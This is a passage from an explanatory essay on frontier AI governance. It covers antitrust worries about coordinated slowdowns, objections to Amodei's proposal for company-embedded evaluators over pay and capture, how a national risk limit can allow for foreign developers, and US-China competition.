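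These critics have a point, because a slowdown can protect whoever is ahead. But the danger of collusion is a reason for the government to set the limit itself rather than to have no limit. Lawyers still disagree about how much companies can do without a government limit. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law can separate genuine safety cooperation from collusion, or whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection.

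### Enforcement and developers abroad

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's evaluators would have too little power. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also expects pay to be a problem, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much has a strong reason to apply for one and to avoid annoying a future employer. Karpf compares this to the position of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

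This objection is strong against voluntary evaluators but weaker against Amodei's full proposal, which calls on governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. Even then, the authority would need to pay the evaluators well from public funds or a levy on the industry, and restrict how soon they could work for a company they had assessed. Otherwise the same problem would affect every option that relies on their estimates.

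A national authority can't assign a share to a developer outside its jurisdiction, but it can subtract the risk from foreign developers before setting domestic shares. If two foreign developers pose a risk of 0.3% each, an authority that wants to keep the worldwide total at 1% has only 0.4% left for domestic shares and reserves. If the foreign risk alone exceeds 1%, no domestic limit can bring the total down to 1%.

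Critics also fear that a domestic slowdown would let China catch up. Huamani reports that the Trump administration has been vocal about wanting American companies to outpace Chinese ones. Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and wants both talks with China and continued export controls. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the American models they could steal or distil would be less capable. That effect depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American models, which is disputed.

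The AI Futures Project also suggests setting the limit at the level the United States could achieve alone, then tightening it if China adopts similar rules and loosening it if China speeds up. Loosening the limit may be politically realistic, but it would allow more risk at home just as the risk from abroad was rising.
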